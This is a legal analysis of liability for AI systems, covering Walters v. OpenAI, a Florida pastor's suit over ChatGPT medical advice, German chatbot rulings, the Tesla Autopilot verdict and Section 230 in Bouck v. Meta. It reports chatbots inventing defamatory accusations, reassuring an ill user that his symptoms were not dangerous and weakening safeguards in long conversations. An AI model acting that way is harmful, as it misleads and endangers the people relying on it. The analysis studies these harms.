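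Florida's supreme court took the opposite approach in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman shot a customer in a shop's parking lot. The court held that a negligent defendant cannot reduce its share by blaming an intentional criminal whose act was a foreseeable result of its negligence. The legislature has since changed this for suits against property owners, but OpenAI is not being sued as one. If the rule applies to a chatbot, Joshi's proof that OpenAI foresaw this kind of attack could determine both whether OpenAI is liable and how much it pays. Ikner, the other defendant, is unlikely to have enough money to pay a large share.

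## Walters v. OpenAI: a warning that protected the developer

Chatbots also do harm by making false statements, which developers call *hallucinations*. Developers have not managed to eliminate them, and say so in notices beside the text box. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court held in May 2025 that such notices helped to defeat a claim.

Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of either. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, made to a third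 person, that harms the subject's reputation. The speaker must also have been at least negligent about whether the statement was true.

Judge Tracie Cason denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024 without giving reasons. After discovery she granted OpenAI summary judgment, so she ruled on evidence, unlike Judge Conway in *Garcia*. According to *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026), Cason found three independent reasons why Walters could not win. She concluded that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters had no damages to recover.

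### What the journalist knew

In its 2023 motion to dismiss, OpenAI quoted the general notice then shown immediately below ChatGPT's text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The terms of use contained a similar caution.

Riehl also got warnings about his particular request. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link he gave it and that it had no information about the period when the foundation sued, but it still produced a summary. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the passage in which Cason relied on these warnings.

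Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the output. He had used ChatGPT before and knew that it could give "flat-out fictional responses". He also sat on the board of the foundation for which Walters was a spokesman. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he also admitted he had not believed it. Cason concluded that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience, who had seen those warnings, would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it.

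It is hard to tell how much difference the line under the text box made by itself. Suppose that 3 of every 100 answers contain made-up information. The line appears under all 100, so it doesn't help a reader find the three. ChatGPT's message about the link gave Riehl an excellent reason to distrust one specific answer, since the software was summarising a document it could not open. A case in which the reader had seen only the general line would be harder for OpenAI, and Cason did not have to decide it. Goldman observes that if the general disclaimers are enough, this kind of lawsuit can't succeed. Other suits have not resolved the point. Haynes Boone's survey includes one that settled and one that went to arbitration.

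According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had argued that a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not prevent liability. He called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway. Defamation law gives him some support, because people who repeat a rumour generally can't escape liability by adding that it is only a rumour. But Riehl, unlike many of a gossip's listeners, didn't believe the story.

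### Whether releasing a model that makes things up is negligent

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. The notices warning Riehl about errors helped OpenAI's defense, but they were also good evidence that OpenAI knew this.

Cason rejected the argument. She knew of no case in which a publisher was negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She reasoned that Walters's rule would impose strict liability, because a developer that operated a large language model would be liable for its errors however much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to avoid such errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony.

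As a public figure, Walters also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings about them ruled out actual malice. OpenAI's knowledge that its model would sometimes be wrong did not mean it knew the statement about Walters was false.

Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them and will probably always meet them, while smaller developers may not. Outside defamation, courts have long been willing to find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have received storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

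### What carries over to product liability

The negligence reasoning also applies well to product liability. Besides showing that the developer knew of a flaw, a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution it failed to take. In Riehl's case, an obvious precaution was for ChatGPT to refuse to summarise a document it could not open. Walters would have needed evidence that OpenAI could have built this safeguard and that a reasonable company would have.

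Cason's objection to strict liability does not carry over to a product case, where the plaintiff may be entitled to claim strict liability. The plaintiff must still prove a defect, and legal scholars disagree about whether a false answer that nobody knows how to prevent counts as one. In California, the gap in Walters's evidence would also weaken a design claim less, because under *Barker* the maker has to justify the design.

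Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes another part of the order, in which Cason accepted that OpenAI had used "reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT", partly because of its "robust and recurrent warnings". That reasoning fits awkwardly with product law where courts follow comment l of the Restatement (Third), under which a warning does not replace a reasonable safer design.

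Walters could not have brought a claim under section 402A, which covers only physical harm. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction, according to ABA Journal.

The warnings mattered in *Walters* because they affected how Riehl understood the words on his screen. In a failure-to-warn claim, the court instead asks whether the user had enough information to avoid getting hurt. The warnings Riehl saw worked by that measure, because he doubted the answer, checked it and did no harm with it. Most people who bring product claims over false answers, however, believed those answers.

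### The pastor who believed ChatGPT

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells that had once forced him to stop mid-sermon. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that over time ChatGPT stopped recommending that he see a doctor and told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous". It also told him to trust that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He spent weeks in a recliner. In July 2025 he was hospitalized with a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

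Winters sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice discouraged him from seeking treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026) lists claims of negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine".

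OpenAI's spokesman responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). That is good advice, but whether OpenAI failed to warn Winters depends on what he saw while he was ill.

Almost every fact that helped OpenAI with Riehl is either missing in Winters's case or weighs against OpenAI. Riehl could check the summary against the real complaint, but Winters could check his answer only by going to a doctor, which ChatGPT had allegedly stopped recommending. That recommendation was a specific warning, and a patient might reasonably conclude from its disappearance that he no longer needed to go.

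OpenAI could still argue that Winters, who could barely leave his chair, should have called a doctor whatever ChatGPT told him, since most adults have heard that chatbots make mistakes. A jury may agree, but in California that would usually reduce his damages rather than defeat his claim. OpenAI would have a complete defense on causation if it could show that he would have stayed at home anyway.

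A warning that OpenAI relied on in *Walters* may help Winters. It described the model as "not fully reliable" and singled out high-stakes uses, according to *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024). If OpenAI knew that errors mattered most in such uses, his lawyers can ask why it did not give a stronger warning when someone described worrying symptoms. OpenAI's post about safeguards weakening in long conversations is less useful to him because it appeared in August 2025, after he had gone to hospital.

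His complaint also refers to OpenAI's public statements about GPT-4o. Walters had similarly argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool while warning people not to trust it, according to Law360's *Man Says OpenAI Pushed AI It Knew 'Spits Out Lies'* (2025). Advertising that contradicts a warning can undermine it, and a jury heard that argument about a car in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### Whether "can make mistakes" is specific enough

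An adequate warning generally has to convey what the danger is and how serious it is. In *Murray v. Wilson Oak Flooring Co.* (1973), a can of floor adhesive carried a warning not to use it near fire or flame. The vapour exploded while a man was spreading the adhesive near pilot lights. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the warning inadequate because it did not make clear that pilot lights a few feet away were dangerous. "Can make mistakes" is vaguer than "near fire or flame" and does not mention any injury.

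A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is probably good enough for someone who gets a wrong date for a battle. It is much weaker for the flaws that developers have described in their own publications. A user who reads it will probably think of factual errors, not of software that becomes more reassuring as he becomes more ill, or whose safeguards weaken after hundreds of messages. A plaintiff can compare the developer's detailed acknowledgment with the short notice and ask why users got only the notice.

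Developers can reply that they cannot list every subject on which a model might be wrong, and the court in *Anderson* worried about warnings too broad to be useful. But a chatbot, unlike a can of glue, can show different warnings to different people. It could tell only users who report repeated dizziness to see a doctor promptly. If it gave that warning in every conversation about a cold, people would soon learn to ignore it.

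A user who never noticed the warning under the text box has the causation problem that came up in *Garcia*. He can argue that the warning was too small, or too familiar, for anyone to notice. How many people notice the warning, and how many check an answer because of it, are factual questions that the developer is best placed to test. A plaintiff could request any such tests in discovery.

### Two German rulings on what users know

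In the Georgia case that OpenAI won, the reader distrusted ChatGPT. In 2026, two German courts rejected the broader argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the first case. A user asked the chatbot on a cosmetic treatment clinic's website whether the two doctors who run the clinic, known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, but neither doctor had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law.

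The clinic argued that customers know chatbots are unreliable and check what they say. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm found no general experience to support this. It thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because machines seem less prone to error than people. It also thought the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The judges cited no research for their view of consumers, so it rests on common sense, as does the opposite view.

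The court also held that the clinic should have foreseen that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer. After the association complained, the clinic stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which persuaded the judges that it could reasonably have done so before launch. This is compatible with Cason's ruling. She refused to find negligence from general knowledge that a model makes mistakes, while the Hamm court also had a predictable question and a simple fix. An American plaintiff with those two facts would have a much better case than Walters did, although the rules on later repairs might keep evidence of the filter out of a negligence claim.

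The clinic could still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice as of June 2026, according to CMS, an international law firm.

The second case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary linking them to subscription traps and to businesses they had no connection to. The Munich Regional Court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026).

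Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages. The court answered that being able to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link.

The Munich judges asked how an unbiased, reasonable public would understand the summary, while Cason asked how a reader in Riehl's position would. The Munich judges' question is closer to the consumer expectations test, under which one unusually sceptical reader would matter less.

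However, neither German court rejected a prominent disclaimer. The clinic relied on what consumers supposedly already knew, and the Munich court noted that the summary did not hint that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Both courts were also deciding whether to order a company to stop, which does not require proof of fault in Germany, so neither had to consider how much a clear warning would count against a claim for damages.

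## Benavides v. Tesla: a limitation disclosed in the owner's manual

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla liable for $243 million over a crash, even though the owner's manual had clearly warned drivers where not to use the Autopilot system and what it might fail to stop for. The manual's warnings were far more detailed than the line under ChatGPT's text box.

### The crash and the manual

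On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

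Judge Beth Bloom set out the undisputed facts five weeks before the verdict, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road and stay in control throughout. On this kind of road the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee had overridden that limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car continued to steer itself. Its software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake.

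Tesla had covered most of this in the manual:

- Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads".
- Drivers should not use it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists.
- The cruise control could not detect everything and, especially above 50 miles per hour, might not brake for some stationary vehicles.
- Depending on it to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death.

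McGee never read the manual, but each time he switched on Autosteer, he saw an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

### The verdict

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo went to trial on two strict liability claims, defective design and failure to warn. Bloom had dismissed their claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiffs had suggested that a mistake in AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, but they had no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. The misrepresentation claim failed because they themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

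On August 1, 2025, the jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and 67 percent on McGee, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla therefore owed:

- Compensation: $129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million
- Punitive damages: $200 million
- Total: $242.6 million

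The jury found that Tesla had sold a vehicle "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage", as *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* reports. That wording does not identify the defect. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) listed three design theories the plaintiffs had put to the jury: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, it monitored drivers poorly, and it did not brake for the Tahoe. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning is also a defect. Tesla asked for a new trial if the evidence was too weak to support any one of these theories.

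### Why the written warnings did not end the case

Before trial, Tesla argued that it owed McGee no warning because every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that Tesla's own publicity made it debatable whether this danger was obvious.

The plaintiffs first challenged the name "Autopilot". The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that the name is misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Tesla had also claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he asked how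 much safer than a person the system had to be "for it to be OK to not monitor the car".

McGee did not believe that Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. Bloom held that this was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, which depends on what a reasonable person would think. Although the statements could not support a misrepresentation claim by two bystanders, they could undermine Tesla's argument that nobody needed a warning.

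The evidence has weaknesses. Most of the surveyed drivers did not think the car could drive itself, and Tesla complains that the plaintiffs used Musk's predictions about future cars to criticize a 2019 model.

Drivers or their families may be able to sue over the marketing directly. In a California case, a driver died when his Model S hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading in May 2025 and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. Tesla has since settled.

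Tesla next argued that McGee personally knew the risk. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can accept responsibility for the car and still overestimate how much Autopilot will help, so Bloom left the question to the jury.

She then considered the on-screen messages, which told drivers what to do but not what might happen if they didn't. Florida courts treat such a message as an instruction, which does not satisfy the duty to warn.

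The manual mentioned injury and death, and its wording seemed clear to Bloom. Under a Florida rule also raised in *Garcia*, a user who never read a warning usually cannot claim that it was inadequate. But Bloom applied an exception for cases where the warning may have gone unread because of how the maker delivered it. The plaintiffs said that the manual existed only in electronic form. Their expert Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems, testified that it was hard to access and that Tesla could not ensure that drivers saw it. A jury could still have found that McGee knew there was a manual and simply never looked at it.

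Tesla's best warning was probably the alert on the display about 66 seconds before the impact, which warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The alert addressed the relevant risk and came at nearly the right time. The plaintiffs answered that the car later detected the obstacles themselves and gave no audible warning of them.

### Restricting the system instead of warning about it

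The plaintiffs also used the manual to attack the design. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, cited it to show that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot in places where it was not designed to work. He said Tesla should have used *geofencing*, in which software checks the car's location and blocks a feature outside approved areas. This argument relies on the same reasoning as the rule that a warning may not excuse a design the maker could have fixed.

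Bloom's order describes strong evidence that Tesla could have confined Autopilot to its intended roads. The car could already tell what class of road it was on, and Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a door was open or the seat belt was unfastened. One of Tesla's own experts admitted that the company could have set this limit and had chosen not to. General Motors did confine its system. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

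Tesla replies that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. It says the Cadillac needed tighter limits because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also argues that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use systems like Autopilot, and that geofencing would have removed a safety feature from roads where it might help. These are serious points, because if the lack of geofencing is a defect, almost every comparable car was defective. But other manufacturers' practices do not explain why Tesla told its customers not to use Autosteer on these roads and still let it work there.

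Florida plaintiffs do not have to prove that a safer design existed, since they can rely on the consumer expectations test alone. The feasibility of a safer design mattered most for punitive damages. Bloom held that a jury could find reckless disregard for human life because Tesla had refused to geofence the system after being warned of the danger, even though it could have done so.

The driver-monitoring theory relied on Tesla's own data about McGee. If a driver ignored repeated alerts, the car disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and on average have Autopilot running again within two and a half minutes. Moore thought a week's suspension would have changed his behaviour. Tesla objected that there was no evidence for this, but Bloom pointed out that Tesla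 had since introduced such a suspension.

### Dividing the fault between driver and maker

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. According to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*, Tesla said after the verdict that he was "solely at fault" and that the case "was never about Autopilot". Tesla also said that his foot was on the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot.

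Bloom answered that an injury can have more than one cause. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, so his inattention was part of their explanation of the crash. To win, they had to show that a defect was a substantial factor, but not necessarily the main one. The jury seems to have accepted this, though it assigned McGee two-thirds of the blame.

McGee's share of the fault reduced what the victims could collect from Tesla, even though they had done nothing wrong. He was not a defendant, so the judgment does not require anyone to pay the other $86.4 million.

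A driver who sues over his own injuries is in a worse position. Under a 2023 Florida statute, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault for his own harm recovers nothing. If McGee had been injured himself, in a crash after that law took effect, his 67 percent share of the fault would have ended his case. In California he would have recovered a third of his damages. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* is therefore more useful to someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of talking to ChatGPT, than to a user who ignored a warning and got hurt.

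### The appeal

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending there.

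NetChoice, a technology trade group that supports Tesla, argues against liability on the ground that the award holds a 2019 car to today's standards. Florida law does require juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, unlike California's hindsight approach.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom said *Banner* was different because its record lacked the evidence she had seen of Tesla's knowledge and of an available fix. Tesla says the two records are materially identical and that a federal court must follow *Banner*.

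The parties also dispute the amount of punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits them to three times its own share of the compensation, while the plaintiffs say the multiple applies to the whole $129 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs' reading would set the limit at $387 million, well above the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least impose a three-times cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation it owes.

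| If the court upholds liability and | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total, about |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the award alone | $200 million | $243 million |
| caps it at three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170 million |
| accepts Tesla's constitutional limit | $42.6 million | $85 million |
| strikes it out | none | $43 million |

### Applying the case to chatbots

Nobody disputed that a Model S is a product or that a collision caused the injuries. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have to establish both points. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product only in part, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. On causation, words usually hurt people through what a reader decides to do, whereas Autopilot was itself steering the car. Tesla also could not defend Autopilot's steering as speech.

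If a court treats a chatbot as a product, Bloom's reasoning about the manual is the easiest part of her order to reuse. She let a jury decide whether a manual inside the car was too hard to reach, and a system card on a developer's website is even further from the user. Under the Florida rule, a notice that tells users to check the answers without mentioning any injury also looks more like an instruction than a warning. However, Bloom's order, like Conway's, does not bind other courts.

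Geofencing is harder to apply to a chatbot. A car can look up what kind of road it is on, but a chatbot has to work out from the text whether a user is in danger or writing a novel. Software can, however, limit the length of a conversation by counting messages. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, so someone hurt after that date could ask why it did not end or restart very long conversations, at least for children. OpenAI could answer, as Tesla does, that the limit would take a useful tool away from the many people who use it safely. Moore's argument was also simpler because Tesla had written that Autosteer was only for certain roads, while OpenAI disclosed a weakness in long conversations without telling users that ChatGPT was only for short ones.

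## Bouck v. Meta: Section 230 and text written by a model

Internet companies can often argue that somebody else supplied the material that caused the harm, a defense Tesla lacked because it had written the software steering George McGee's car. *Section 230*, a federal statute from 1996, usually protects companies that can make this argument, even if they knew about the material. If the statute also covers what a chatbot writes, much of the evidence about known flaws may never reach a jury. The closest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about advertisements that lured people into buying a nearly worthless Chinese stock.

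### What the statute protects

The statute's key sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A company that relies on it has to establish three things:

- It provides or uses an *interactive computer service*, which is roughly any service that gives many people access to a server. Facebook is one, and ChatGPT almost certainly is too.
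- The information came from another *information content provider*. That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that helped create a post loses the protection even if a user did most of the work.
- The claim would treat the company as the *publisher or speaker* of that information. A claim that Facebook should have deleted a libellous post does this. A claim that a Facebook van ran someone over does not.

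The statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, including product liability law.

Under Section 230, a company's knowledge matters little. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and told AOL repeatedly that the advertisements were fake. A federal appeals court held that the statute protected AOL anyway. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. A company can therefore admit that its users post dangerous material without becoming liable for it. The law treats an admission about the company's own model differently only if the model's output is not someone else's information.

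The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set its test for joint creation in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flatmate-matching website made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court held that a company loses Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The website therefore lost protection for its compulsory questions but kept it for what users wrote in a blank box for extra comments.

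### Two rulings on the same day

Judge Richard Seeborg, who also refused to pause the Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI, decided two cases about stock fraud on March 24, 2026.

In *Bouck*, fraudsters ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financiers seemed to endorse investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. People who clicked were taken to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days of January 2025, then collapsed to 15 cents when it became known that the fraudsters' partners had been selling. The investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to a later order in the case (*Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,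 2026).

The plaintiffs sued Meta over three tools it offers advertisers. Two of the tools choose the format of an advertisement or recombine the advertiser's own pictures and text. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images. The fraudsters allegedly used these tools to make at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied all the false content. In response, Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, according to the long extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week. The tool repeated that offer and added lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from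 a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without a fraudster's prompt, but he called the language "still the creation of Meta". If the investors could prove their allegations, Meta would lose its Section 230 protection.

The plaintiffs in the other case were financial professionals whose names and faces the fraudsters had used. The fraudsters had impersonated John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, to promote a company that later lost about 90 percent of its market value within minutes. Seeborg dismissed the complaint in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They had argued that Meta helped develop the advertisements by using its algorithms to show them to more people. Seeborg replied that the fraudsters alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and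 that Meta's promotion tools were "content neutral".

Meta was therefore protected when it spread a false advertisement but potentially liable when its software helped to write one. The difference came partly from how the lawyers pleaded the cases. Suddeth's complaint described scammers uploading finished advertisements and never alleged that Meta helped to make them.

The commentary *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) quotes the distinction Seeborg drew in *Bouck*: a service may "structure the information provided by users" but not "create the information itself". Structuring users' information describes a search engine fairly well, but most of what people use ChatGPT for is creating information.

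### What a company knows when only software has looked

The *Bouck* investors also accused Meta of aiding and abetting the fraud. That claim requires actual knowledge, as it did against Google in *Garcia*. Meta said it relied heavily on automated review and did not know what the advertisements contained.

Seeborg found this answer "confounding". He thought the advertisements were so ridiculous on their face that, if Meta's review had passed them, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Meta had chosen to have software do the review, and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. He added that Meta might have known earlier, when a fraudster asked its AI tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

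OpenAI's software likewise processed what Phoenix Ikner allegedly typed before the shooting at Florida State University. If other judges accept Seeborg's view, a developer could have actual knowledge of a conversation that no employee had read. But Seeborg spent little time on the point, and Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* criticizes him for taking on the question of when a machine "knows" something and dealing with it superficially. His inference also depended on how absurd the advertisements were, so it may not extend to questions that look innocent.

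Seeborg also let the negligence claim proceed. He did not require a special relationship between Meta and the investors, because Meta had allegedly done more than stand by while others committed fraud. Plaintiffs who cannot rely on *Tarasoff*, the case about a therapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim, could make the same argument about a chatbot that helped plan a crime.

### Why the investors lost anyway

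Meta moved to dismiss again and won on June 11, 2026. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with the purchase or sale" of certain securities, including shares listed on national exchanges. Congress passed the Act because investors were using state law to avoid the strict federal rules for securities fraud suits.

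The investors lost because of the same argument that had overcome Section 230. They had said that Meta itself made some of the false statements, so the advertisements were not just other people's information. But a claim that a defendant's false statements led someone to buy shares is a securities fraud claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. The investors replied that the advertisements never mentioned the stock and had only drawn them into the WhatsApp groups. Seeborg thought they were trying to "have it both ways", because the 1998 Act barred the suit if the advertisements had influenced their purchases, and Meta had not caused their losses if the advertisements had not.

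Goldman calls it the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" when plaintiffs get around Section 230 with an argument that then ruins the rest of their case. Something similar happened in *Roommates.com*. The plaintiffs got past Section 230 in 2008 but lost in 2012 because the court decided that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

The *Bouck* investors may still sue under federal securities law, though Goldman doubts that they will. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason, and the plaintiffs have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026). Those appeals are about securities law and may not address Section 230.

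The 1998 Act is irrelevant to a family suing over a death, but the family faces a similar difficulty. The more firmly it argues that a chatbot's words are the developer's own, the more natural the developer's First Amendment defence becomes.

*Bouck* is also a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) had already cautioned that Seeborg was only assuming the allegations were true, that his decision bound nobody else, and that the Ninth Circuit might never endorse it. Since June, defendants can also point out that he lacked jurisdiction over the case.

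### Whether a chatbot's answer is somebody else's information

Developers have a reasonable argument that Section 230 protects them. A language model learns from text that other people wrote, and it writes only when a user prompts it. Courts already protect algorithms that sort or match users' content without altering it. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) explains that a developer might extend this reasoning to a chatbot that processes every prompt in the same neutral way. The statute's definition of an interactive computer service also includes the makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a chatbot digests content when it summarises an article.

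An older case partly supports the argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results had joined fragments of two unrelated court cases, which made it look as if Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. No human had written that combination. A federal appeals court still protected Google, because the company had only trimmed and displayed text from another website.

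The user can also be largely responsible for a chatbot's answer. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. Miers still thinks developers are at least partly the creators of what their chatbots write and therefore fall outside Section 230. She would prefer a new kind of immunity designed for AI.

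The case against protection starts with the statute's phrase "in whole or in part". A developer can lose protection without being the only author, so it is not enough to show that a user supplied the prompt and strangers supplied the training data. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that is later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not ...". His opinion is useful evidence of the statute's purpose, but courts interpret the words Congress passed and give little weight to a sponsor's recollection decades later.

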